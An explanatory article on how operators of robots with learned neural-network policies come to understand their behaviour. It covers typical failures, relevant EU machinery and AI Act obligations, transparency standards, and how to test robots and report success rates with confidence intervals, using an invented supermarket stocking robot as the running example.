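# How operators come to understand robots that have learned their behaviour

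## What an operator needs to understand about a robot that has learned its behaviour

For most of their history, industrial robots have followed programs in which an engineer specified each movement and condition, and they carried these out the same way every time. A growing number of robots now learn their behaviour through training. Developers record people doing a task, or let the robot practise it, and a computer adjusts a neural network until the network's output reproduces the task. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can simply read it back afterwards. Operators still need to know what the robot will do, when it will fail and how to respond when it does.

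A hypothetical wheeled robot with one arm restocks supermarket shelves at night. Its developers steered the arm by remote control through several thousand demonstrations and trained a network on the recordings. The network is a learned policy, a mapping from what the robot senses to what it does that comes from data or trial and error instead of written rules. Zewe (2022), in *How to help humans understand robots*, describes a policy as a mathematical function that gives each possible action a probability, so the robot may move differently when it faces the same shelf again. A robot foundation model is a large learned policy meant to do many tasks on request, often from instructions in plain language ("put the soup on the second shelf").

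An operator is anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the robot (the list follows European machinery law). The invented robot's operators therefore include the night clerk who starts it, the technician who replaces a worn gripper and the cleaner who wipes the camera lens. A supervisor is an operator who watches an autonomous mobile machine from a distance and can stop it, start it or send it to a safe position. The invented supermarket chain employs one supervisor for twelve stores. All of these people have a mental model of the robot, which they use to predict and explain what it does. Transparency means giving them information that can correct this model, in a form they can use. That information covers what the robot does, why, and within what limits.

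### Why a learned policy is harder to picture than a program

If a programmed stocking robot skipped a shelf because the gap was narrower than the box, a technician could find the rule in its code. A robot that has learned its behaviour may instead use a neural network, which contains a very large set of numbers, none of which means "skip narrow gaps". The robot may seem to follow that rule only because of a coincidence in the recordings it learned from.

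Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick a green ball from between two red ones with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. One kind left the arm motionless in its rest pose in 96% of attempts. A technician could not have found the cause in the code, because no line told the arm to wait. The recordings began with a short idle stretch before the demonstrator moved, so the training data showed an arm at rest staying at rest. When Cowling cut the idle stretch from the data, success rose from 2 attempts in 40 to 34 in 70.

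Success seems to depend on how close a situation is to the training data. Cowling tested ten ball positions. The two hardest, with success rates of 22% and 25% across all the policies, were 60 and 38 millimetres from the nearest ball in the smallest training set, which held 12 demonstrations. The easiest, at 45%, was 9 millimetres away. Ten positions are too few to settle the matter, and the link disappeared among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, where every position was within about a centimetre of a training example. But the pattern explains much of an operator's difficulty. An operator who has never seen the training data can't tell which positions are far from it, so all ten look equally easy. Researchers have the same trouble. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) points out that when a robot does the dishes in a new kitchen, it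 is often unclear how far, if at all, the policy has gone beyond its training data.

Small changes in a scene can also have large effects, and people are poor judges of which changes will have them. *M-WAM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising a simulated robot's cameras by five centimetres lowered the success rates of four published policies by 39 to 57 percentage points. Cutting the brightness of the images to 30% lowered them by only 7 to 12 points. Most people would probably have guessed the reverse. A fifth policy, developed by Wu and colleagues, lost under 7 points in either case, though the researchers recalibrated its depth measurements after moving the cameras. Results on a real robot were just as uneven. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a policy trained with several camera positions that put headphones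 on a stand in only 5 of 30 attempts from positions outside its training. An improved version succeeded in 14 of 30, and closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts. Lighting had a fairly small effect in the simulation but a large one on one of Cowling's policies, with which the arm left its rest pose in 2 of 50 attempts in ordinary room light and 16 of 50 under brighter light.

How sensitive a robot is to changed conditions depends on its particular policy, and ordinary operation does not reveal it. Three of the policies that Wu and colleagues compared score about 98% on a standard simulated test. When cameras, lighting, backgrounds and layout are changed, they average 83%, 51% and 23%. An operator who had watched them only under standard conditions could not have told them apart. In the invented store, the cleaner who knocks the camera mount while wiping the lens may change the robot's behaviour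 more than a dead ceiling lamp would.

Updating a robot with further training can change behaviour that the update wasn't meant to affect. A programmer can change one rule and leave the others alone, but further training adjusts the same network that produces all the robot's behaviour. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot foundation model on five tasks in turn and tested it on a real arm, scoring it from 0 to 100 with credit for partial completion. After the fifth task, the policy scored 20 on the first and 0 on the second, while policies trained on those tasks alone had scored 100 and 97.5. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a subtler loss on a real two-armed robot. Extra training on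 picking up objects restored the robot's grip, but it then took a green cube when the instruction named a purple one, and it stopped carrying objects to their containers.

Researchers disagree about how common such losses are. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these models forget surprisingly little as they learn new tasks. Zhu and colleagues respond that tests of this kind ran in simulation, on tasks that resemble one another and that the pretraining data may already cover. They also found that mixing stored demonstrations of old tasks into the new training kept the first two scores at 100 and 95. Developers can therefore prevent the losses, but an operator cannot tell from the outside whether they did.

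Even retraining on identical data can change how a robot behaves. Cowling trained four copies of one policy on the same 200 demonstrations, with different random starting values. In ten attempts each, the copies left the rest pose 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. An operator who has watched one copy for months may therefore be wrong about how the next will behave.

### The questions an operator must be able to answer

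No operator needs to know how the network computes its output. The knowledge that matters at work comes down to five questions, given here with the invented stocking robot in mind:

- What will the robot do next? The clerk needs to know whether the arm will swing into the aisle before walking past it.
- Why is it doing that? A robot that passes over a shelf may have found it full, or may have failed to recognise the product.
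- Where does it fail? The answer takes in the operating limits, meaning the tasks, objects, places and conditions for which someone has tested and approved the robot's behaviour. It also takes in the task success rate, the share of attempts that the robot completes, and the known failure cases, each a description of a particular way in which the robot fails at a task.
- How does a failure look as it starts? A jar that tilts in the gripper gives the clerk a second or two.
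- What should the operator do then? Stopping the arm is right when it presses against a shelf and may be wrong when it holds a glass bottle at head height.

The question of what a failure looks like is probably the hardest to answer from experience. An arm that will never start looks exactly like one that is about to start, and a supervisor with twelve stores on a screen would see a still picture in either case. Some of Cowling's rollouts did start late. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (Booth, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a review of 35 papers on people teaching robots and learning about them, cites an observation that robot failures are seldom expressive and that the robot typically just stops.

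How much each question matters also depends on the job. The cleaner can do without most of the "why" but must know that the position of the camera is critical. The technician needs to know the failure cases in detail, including which ones a repair could cause.

Understanding, in this sense, is how accurately a person answers questions about the robot. Trust is the willingness to rely on it. A clerk may rely on a robot whose failures she cannot foresee, or refuse to use one whose behaviour she predicts very well. A prediction test measures objective understanding by asking people what the robot will do in a given situation and comparing their answers with what it does. Subjective understanding is how well people believe they understand the robot, which is distinct from both trust and objective understanding.

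### Where first beliefs come from

People bring expectations to any robot they meet. Booth and colleagues write that people form mental models of a robot just by watching it or interacting with it, with or without conscious thought. Booth told Zewe that people "will build them anyway", whether or not anyone helps them.

Operators build much of their understanding of a robot by analogy. According to analogical transfer theory, which Booth and colleagues take from cognitive psychology, a person who meets something unfamiliar (the target) searches memory for something familiar (the base). The person matches the relations in the base to those in the target, applies conclusions from the base to the target, and then checks whether they hold. People are bad at recalling a base with a similar structure, so they may well settle for one that is similar on the surface.

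The obvious comparison for the invented stocking robot is a human shelf-stacker. A person who can shelve soup tins can also do it from a slightly different angle, under a weaker lamp, or after learning to shelve bread. These abilities seem too natural to check, but a learned policy may lack any of them. The clerk may instead compare the robot to a familiar machine, such as a conveyor or an older programmed robot. This is safer in some respects, but it leads the clerk to expect that whatever worked yesterday will work today, which may not be true of the policy. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) attributes many failed interactions to people applying their intuitive theory of other minds to technical artefacts whose inner workings are very different. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) warns that human-like design may lead people to assume that a robot learns as humans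 do, as well as having human-like abilities. For example, a clerk might move the arm aside and expect it to remember the correction.

People form expectations of a robot from its shape before it has moved. Booth told Zewe that a robot arm that resembles a human arm but moves differently is hard to learn, because people map one onto the other. In an experiment that Booth and colleagues review, participants predicted an arm's human-like movements in new settings better than movements that favoured the shoulder over the wrist. Showing them examples beforehand helped, but less than the experimenters had expected. A robot's voice can also shift beliefs about it. In *The advisor robot* (2006), a humanoid robot gave people health advice, and they tended to think it more knowledgeable when it had a male voice, although the voice was a design choice and carried no information about what the robot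 knew.

Operators hear other people's accounts of a robot even earlier. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) describes a study in which people met identical chatbots under different descriptions, among them "a toddler" and "a trained professional". The descriptions changed how warm and competent the chatbot seemed, and whether people intended to keep using it after trying it. Films and news reports also describe robots. The interviewers for *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (2022) considered people's mental models so fragile that they worded their questions vaguely to avoid suggesting an image of a robot. Sales demonstrations are given without such caution and tend to come first. Users often anchor their view of a robot's abilities on their initial experiences, according to another study in Booth and colleagues' review. Someone who has seen only successes may overestimate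 what the robot can do.

As a remedy, Booth and colleagues recommend the variation theory of learning, which holds that people discover what matters about a thing by seeing some aspects change while others stay fixed. The theory prescribes an order. Suppose the aspect to learn about is lighting, and the robot is the invented one:

1. Repetition: the robot shelves the same tin in the same place under the same light, several times.
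2. Contrast: only the light changes.
3. Generalisation: the light stays dim while the products and shelves change.
4. Fusion: everything varies, as it does on a working night.

The support for this order comes from classrooms, where teachers have used it to teach mathematics, chemistry and vocabulary. None of the 35 robot papers followed it from start to finish, so for robots it is a well-founded proposal that has not yet been shown to work. Booth adds that people also need to see the robot get things wrong, a recommendation experimenters seldom follow because it seems counterintuitive.

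### How the gaps change as the robot does more on its own

Experience corrects some first beliefs, but the gaps in understanding that remain depend on how much the robot does without instructions. The main field evidence comes from Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*. They spent two years observing a team of scientists working remotely with an exploration rover in the Atacama Desert in Chile. They looked for breakdowns in common ground, by which they mean an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's context, planning and actions. They compared periods when the rover had more autonomy with periods when it had less.

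The breakdowns changed as the rover became more autonomous. While it did little on its own, its users mainly lacked context. They had given the commands, but could not tell what surrounded the robot or what had happened to it on the way. As it did more on its own, they could see what it had done, but mainly struggled to work out why. This was an observational study of one project, so it cannot separate the effect of autonomy from everything else that changed over two years, and the rover predates today's learned policies. The trend is still worrying for learned policies, because greater autonomy makes it more pressing to know why a robot acted, and a learned policy has no written rule that explains it.

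*Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) reports a later experiment in which users had a software stand-in for the robot that commented on their plans before the robot carried them out. Users with the stand-in performed better on an exploration task and formed more accurate mental models of what the robot could do. To check a plan, such a stand-in needs an account of the robot's abilities. Engineers can take much of that account from a programmed robot's design, but for the invented stocking robot, somebody would first have to compile it by testing the robot on each shelf and product.

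## What laws and standards require operators to be told

For robots sold in Europe, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, largely determines how much a manufacturer must tell operators about the results of testing a robot on each shelf and product. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has rules on transparency and human oversight that fit learned behaviour better. In July 2026, however, legislators removed machinery from the direct scope of those rules, and the replacement rules need not apply until August 2028.

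### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes a machine, or has it made, and sells it under their own name. A supermarket chain that built robots for its own stores would also count. Before the machine goes on sale, the manufacturer must assess its risks and meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. Most of these apply only if the machine presents the relevant hazard, but the basic safety principles, the markings and the instructions for use are always required. If the invented stocking robot's arm were too weak to hurt anyone, the robot would still need instructions, but its manufacturer could contest much of what it must display while it works.

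Many home robots probably fall outside the Regulation. Article 2 excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, to the extent that the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry in a private flat is one, because Article 3 does not define the term. If it is, its manufacturer does not have to give the owner any of the information described below, although the other directives have their own safety rules. The Regulation would cover the same humanoid if the manufacturer sold it to hotels.

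This leaves some of the least trained users with the weakest claim to information. The Regulation has rules for non-professional users, but they apply only to machines that are not excluded. Garden machinery seems to be covered, since the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a set of draft minutes, includes a dispute over the safety standard for ride-on lawnmowers.

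### What the manufacturer must supply before use

Under Annex III, the manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce hazards through design, then add protective measures such as guards and sensors, and only then inform users of the remaining risks and any training they need. A warning that the arm may swing into the aisle therefore cannot replace a sensor that stops the arm when someone walks past.

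The table lists the duties most relevant to operators' understanding and gives an example of each for the invented robot. The numbers refer to sections of Annex III.

| Before use, the manufacturer must | Section | For the invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended use | 1.7.4.2(1)(g) | Restocking listed products on listed types of shelf, at night, with the store closed |
| Warn against misuse that experience has shown might occur | 1.1.2(c), 1.7.4.2(1)(h) | Asking for products that nobody has tested |
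| State the risks that remain | 1.1.2(b), 1.7.4.2(1)(l) | The gripper may drop a glass bottle |
| Give instructions for training operators, if necessary | 1.7.4.2(1)(k) | What the clerk must practise before the first night alone |
| Explain how to check that the machine works correctly | 1.1.2(e), 1.7.4.2(1)(e) | How to test the stop button and the detection of people |
| Explain what to do after an accident, breakdown or blockage | 1.7.4.2(1)(q) | How to free an arm wedged in a shelf |
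| Describe maintenance and how to do it safely | 1.7.4.2(1)(r) and (s) | How to clean the lens without moving the camera |
| Specify travel areas, working areas and danger zones | 3.6.3.3 | Which aisles the robot uses and how far the arm reaches |
| Keep sales literature consistent with the instructions on health and safety | 1.7.5 | No video of the robot working among customers if the instructions forbid it |

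A manufacturer could meet every requirement listed and still leave the clerk with a poor idea of when the robot fails. The instructions must cover what to do after a breakdown. They must cover failures only as far as they create a risk, so they can leave out skipped shelves, which endanger nobody. No item requires a description of what a failure looks like as it starts.

The instructions must give the sound level at the operator's workstation if it exceeds 70 decibels, and must otherwise state that it does not. Wherever the manufacturer gives a noise figure, it must also give the measurement uncertainty and describe the machine's operating conditions during the measurement. European law therefore already has a model for reporting a measured property of a machine honestly, but it does not require manufacturers to report the task success rate. They need not even say how often a robot drops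 a bottle, although a dropped bottle is a hazard.

The manufacturer may well have the figures. For autonomous machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, testing and validation behind it. The manufacturer must keep this documentation for the authorities for at least ten years, but the Regulation does not oblige it to give operators a copy.

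#### Where intended use ends

The instructions also help to determine what the manufacturer is responsible for, because the Regulation defines intended use as use in accordance with them. Under the rules on foreseeable misuse, the manufacturer must also allow, in both the design and the instructions, for any use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This limits how far a manufacturer can write very narrow operating limits and blame every failure on the store.

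That phrase could matter a great deal for learned policies. If it is readily predictable that a clerk will expect the robot to adapt as a human shelf-stacker would, the manufacturer has to plan for the clerk who acts on that expectation. Section 1.7.4.1 requires the instructions to take account of any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it does not mention experience. A manufacturer would therefore have a weak argument if it replied that the separate, explicit duty to warn covers only misuse "that experience has shown might occur", and that nobody has much experience with a new kind of robot.

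#### Paper, screens and languages

Under Article 10(7), the manufacturer may supply the instructions digitally. It must then mark on the robot how to find them, let users print and save them, and keep them online for the machine's expected lifetime and for at least ten years. Users must be able to open them during a breakdown, even if they are embedded in the robot's software. A user who asks at the time of purchase can have a free paper copy within a month. In the invented case, the chain's purchasing department would have to ask, since the night clerk is unlikely to be there when the chain signs the contract.

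If non-professionals might foreseeably use the machine, the manufacturer must provide the essential safety information on paper. All instructions must be clear and in a language that users easily understand, as the member state determines. Maintenance instructions for specialists mandated by the manufacturer are an exception and may come in a single EU language that those specialists understand. The exception would not cover a technician employed by the supermarket chain, who could expect a version in the local language.

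In April 2026, the expert group discussed which safety instructions must stay on paper. According to the European Commission's minutes, stakeholders agreed that manufacturers should choose the format based on their risk assessments, and that the official guide to the Regulation should not set rigid rules. The rules on digital documents may also change under a proposal that was still under negotiation in mid-June 2026, according to BILL's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)*, a page on a legislative tracking site. The page lists changes to Annex III but not to Article 10(7).

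### What operators must be able to see during use

Other duties concern the robot itself while it works. Several depend on conditions that a manufacturer should check before treating a duty as met or inapplicable.

| During use, operators must get | Section | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Control information that is unambiguous, easily understood and not so extensive that it overloads them | 1.7.1.1 | None beyond the relevant hazard |
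| A sound or light signal when a fault endangers people | 1.7.1.2 | The machine is running unsupervised |
| A warning before the machine starts | 1.2.2 | The operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the controls do not block starting while someone is in it |
| An interface suited to the operators' foreseeable characteristics | 1.1.6(f) | None beyond the relevant hazard |
| Communication of planned actions | 1.1.6(g) | "Where relevant", and only for machines with self-evolving behaviour |
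| The identity of the software needed for safe operation, at all times | 1.1.9 | The software is necessary for safety |
| A complete and accurate remote view, with alerts | 3.2.4 | "Where relevant", for autonomous mobile machinery |

#### The duty to communicate "why"

Section 1.1.6(g) comes closest to addressing the questions that operators of learned robots have. It calls for a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why", and to respond to people adequately, in words or through gestures and movement.

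The duty is weaker than that wording suggests. It appears in a list of ergonomic principles that the manufacturer must take into account when reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It applies only where relevant, and only to machines with "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Neither Article 3 nor the definitions in Annex III explain "self-evolving".

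Whether the duty to explain planned actions covers the invented stocking robot depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", because the robot's policy stays fixed between updates. On a narrow reading, a self-evolving machine is one that goes on learning after delivery, so the duty doesn't apply to this robot. The general principles of Annex III support this reading, as they require the manufacturer to assess hazards that may arise over the machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. On a wide reading, any behaviour that comes from training instead of a programmer's rules is self-evolving, whenever the training took place. This fits the purpose of the duty better, since operators find a fixed policy just as hard to understand as a changing one. But the narrow reading fits the wording better, and a court seems more likely to adopt it.

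The official guide may favour one interpretation. One of the five groups drafting it deals with AI, but the guide was unfinished in April 2026, and the European Commission confirmed that it would not be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

A manufacturer that explains the robot's plans must also avoid overloading operators. A robot that announces every grasp and gives a reason for it might satisfy section 1.1.6(g) but breach section 1.7.1.1. The Regulation sets no measure of overload, so the designer has to judge how much the robot should explain.

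#### Which software is running

The duty to identify installed software could help operators tell apart policies that behave differently despite identical training data, as Cowling's four copies did. Under section 1.1.9, the machine must be able to show at all times which software it needs to operate safely. A manufacturer could argue that the invented robot doesn't need its policy to operate safely, because a separate scanner stops the arm near people whatever the policy does. On that reading, the robot would have to identify the scanner's software but not the policy that decides where the tins go.

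The same section requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration, but does not require it to show that evidence to operators. Section 1.2.1 also requires logs of safety software versions, kept for five years, and, for self-evolving machines, data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year. These logs and data serve "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. A technician who wants to know why a robot arm stopped cannot rely on these provisions to see the record.

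Retraining might also count as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries it out responsible as a manufacturer. The definition expressly includes digital changes. But a change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk so much that the machine needs new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Retraining a robot to shelve soup would almost certainly not qualify if it only left the robot unable to shelve bread, even if this surprised the clerk.

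#### What the supervisor sees

The rules for remote supervisors are firmer. The invented robot counts as autonomous mobile machinery because it moves between shelves and ensures its own safety functions without constant human involvement. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the robot must be unable to operate unless that function is active. The function must allow the supervisor only to stop the robot, start it or move it to safety, and only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

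The information must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The Regulation describes supervision as "non permanent", so one person may look after twelve stores and have to rely heavily on these alerts. Another ergonomic principle, that manufacturers should avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, also supports relying on alerts.

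An arm that never leaves its rest pose is a hard case, because the supervisor sees it accurately and its position is safe. Whether the robot must raise an alert depends on whether the stall is an unforeseen situation that requires intervention. A manufacturer that had seen such stalls in testing might say it was neither unforeseen nor dangerous. The view that section 3.2.4 requires also doesn't include the robot's reasons for acting, so a supervisor could have that full view and still wonder, like the users of the Atacama rover, why the robot acted as it did.

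### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act contains much of what Annex III lacks, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system (usually its developer) to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's capabilities and limitations, including its tested level of accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. For a stocking robot, this would come close to stating how often it succeeds at a task and under what conditions. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware that people tend to over-rely on automatic output, and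 override or stop it.

#### The change of July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, they take effect almost entirely through changes to the product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Its preamble cites overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law, and the need for simpler rules. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act therefore no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

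The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. At the end of July 2026, Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article from a French occupational-safety organisation, reported that the delegated act was still pending and that no harmonised machinery standards on AI were available. Harmonised standards matter to manufacturers because a product that follows them is presumed to comply.

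Between January 2027 and August 2028, a manufacturer may have only the existing Annex III to work from. On 20 January 2025, the European Commission adopted a request for machinery standards that covers AI-powered safety features, according to its *MEG meeting minutes* (2025). Fifteen months later, participants in the expert group were still concerned that existing standards only partly covered the AI requirements. Until machinery standards on AI exist, a manufacturer of a high-risk system may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

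The list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The omission is understandable because the Machinery Regulation governs products, not workplaces. As a result, the new rules may require the robot's manufacturer to make oversight possible without requiring the supermarket chain, under the same law, to choose and train a suitable supervisor.

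#### Whether the stocking robot is high-risk

An AI system in a machine is high-risk if the machine requires a conformity assessment by an outside body and the system is either a safety component or the machine itself. Under the definition the European Union adopted in 2026, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to the preamble, systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance have no safety function. Shelving tins is automation, but a policy that fails while the arm holds a bottle at head height could hurt someone, so it may still qualify under the second part of the definition.

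The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a safety component, limited to parts sold independently. However, according to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, only the AI Act's definition counts for this purpose.

The condition of an outside assessment is harder to meet. The Machinery Regulation always requires one for safety functions that rely on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. If the invented robot detects people with an ordinary laser scanner and uses its learned policy only to handle products, it seems to fall outside that category, and probably outside the high-risk class too. A person detector that kept learning in the store would fall within the category. The AI rules would then apply to the detector, which operators hardly notice, but not to the policy, whose behaviour they struggle to predict.

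#### AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act is broader. It has applied since February 2025 and covers the staff of any provider or deployer of AI, and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. It originally required these organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that these people had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and training and the context of use, but they need not "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. Legislators made the change because they thought strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

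The supermarket chain could probably meet its duty to support clerks' AI literacy, under Article 4 of the AI Act, with a short course on how learned robots behave, even if the clerk learned nothing from it. Read literally, however, the amended law oddly imposes this duty only if the robot's AI is not high-risk, because only a short list of the Act's articles still applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 4 is not on it.

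### Whether anyone must check that operators understood

Almost all of these duties concern supplying information. Some also set a standard for its quality. Instructions must be "clear, understandable and legible", and displays must be easy to understand. The Machinery Regulation requires the technical documentation to include reports of the tests carried out to verify compliance, but it does not require a test with operators, even though a manufacturer arguably cannot know whether a display is easy to understand until operators have tried it. Article 14 of the AI Act goes further by requiring systems to be designed so that people can understand them, but it does not require proof that anyone does.

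Under the EU's 2009 directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC), employers must also give workers adequate training and comprehensible information about the equipment they use. This directive, too, sets no test of what workers retain.

Standards and rules from outside EU machinery law differ in how near they come to such a test. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades what a system offers its users. Level 0 means no transparency, and the levels above it are roughly these:

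- Level 1: documentation that explains the general principles of operation, with examples of expected behaviour.
- Level 2: the same kind of information in interactive form, such as a simulation.
- Level 3: a function that explains, on request, what the system has just done.
- Level 4: a function that explains, on request, what the system would do in a given situation.
- Level 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and circumstances.

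A stocking robot with a good manual would reach level 1. Level 4 would help the clerk most in predicting the robot's behaviour, but it is probably difficult for a learned policy because the robot would have to work out how it would respond to a scene its cameras are not showing. The levels are useful to buyers who want to write a requirement into a contract, which is difficult to do with the vaguer language of the Machinery Regulation. However, they grade the robot and not its users, so a level 4 robot could still have operators who never ask it anything.

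ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, is closer to the traditional approach. Part 1 covers the robot, Part 2 covers complete applications and the cells in which robots work, and both specify the information that must accompany the product. This division is useful because a robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings, which the company that installs it often knows better than the manufacturer. Because the standard was written for industry, it covers a robot in a supermarket only marginally at best.

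UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems that steer and control a car's speed while the driver remains responsible. During use, the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, for example through the hands and eyes, and escalate its warnings if not. The regulation also addresses the information that manufacturers give drivers and marketing that might lead them to overestimate the system. The car monitors attention, and an attentive driver can still be wrong about which bends the system can handle.

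The text that refers most directly to operators' understanding is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its January 2023 version calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status. It also calls for training and doctrine that operators and commanders use to understand what the system can and cannot do autonomously in realistic conditions, and for periodic review of both. It sets no minimum score for operators. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines designed for military purposes, and no European manufacturer of warehouse or supermarket robots faces a comparable requirement.

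The law requires the invented robot's instructions to be understandable, but it does not require the manufacturer to test whether they are. The manufacturer could still do so by asking a group of night clerks to read the instructions and predict what the robot will do at twenty shelves. It could then correct the passages that misled the clerks and file the results in the technical documentation as some evidence that the instructions are understandable.

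## Finding out what the robot can do and stating it in numbers

To score the clerks' predictions at twenty shelves, the manufacturer must run the robot more than once at each shelf, because it may succeed there and then fail a minute later.

### Running the trials

The tester begins by listing tasks and conditions. For the hypothetical stocking robot, each task pairs a product with a shelf, and the conditions include the lighting, the camera's position and how full the shelf is.

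Next, the tester has to define success precisely, because observers can disagree about the same trial. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two of the three researchers present called this a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise writing detailed criteria beforehand and having someone other than the writer apply them, which exposes gaps in the criteria. For example, "the tin stands upright in its own row and nothing else has fallen" leaves less room for disagreement than "the tin is on the shelf".

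The starting arrangement of objects can affect a robot's success rate as much as the policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies on a real two-armed robot from five arrangements of the shirt. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of attempts overall, but both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester could have raised or lowered either figure considerably by choosing different arrangements. The Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team makes the same point about its own results in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). To compare policies, the team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so those rates are poor predictors of how well a robot would work in a shop.

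The team's procedure is still a good one for manufacturers to copy. The team made 50 real attempts per task, policy and condition. The evaluators matched each scene to a reference image and did not know which policy was running. They answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them.

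Finally, the tester has to state which conditions the tests covered. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this with a table that has one row per condition, giving the passes, the total attempts and the main kinds of failure. Any condition without a row was not tested. The table for its simulated test of Octo-Small, a small robot model, has rows for transparent objects, clutter, low light and thirteen other conditions. The model failed all 68 attempts, 54 by missing the object and 14 by colliding with something.

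### How much a success rate is worth

A success rate from a few attempts is a rough estimate of the true rate, meaning the share the robot would complete over a very long run in the same conditions. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common kind is the 95% Wilson interval. If a tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automating the training of robot policies, gives the formula for its two ends:

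(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeeded and z is 1.96. For 4 successes in 5 attempts, this comes to (0.8 + 0.384 ± 0.520) / 1.768, or 38% to 96%.

The table applies the formula to invented results for the stocking robot. The success rate is 80% for every product tested. The fourth column shows how many failures we would expect in a night of 200 attempts at each end of the interval.

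| Product | Successes | 95% interval | Failures in 200 attempts | What the manufacturer can tell the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jars | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | 7 to 125 | The robot can shelve jars, but it may fail more often than it succeeds. Watch every attempt. |
| Cereal boxes | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 16 to 83 | It probably succeeds more often than it fails. Expect failures every night. |
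| Soup tins | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 27 to 58 | It shelves about four tins in five. Allow time to deal with the rest. |
| Wine bottles | Not tested | None | Unknown | Do not ask the robot to shelve these. |

A clerk who sees only "80%" for both jars and tins would plan the same night's work for each, even if one figure came from far fewer attempts. The number of attempts belongs next to the percentage, and "4 of 5" is at least less misleading than "80%" because it shows how few attempts there were.

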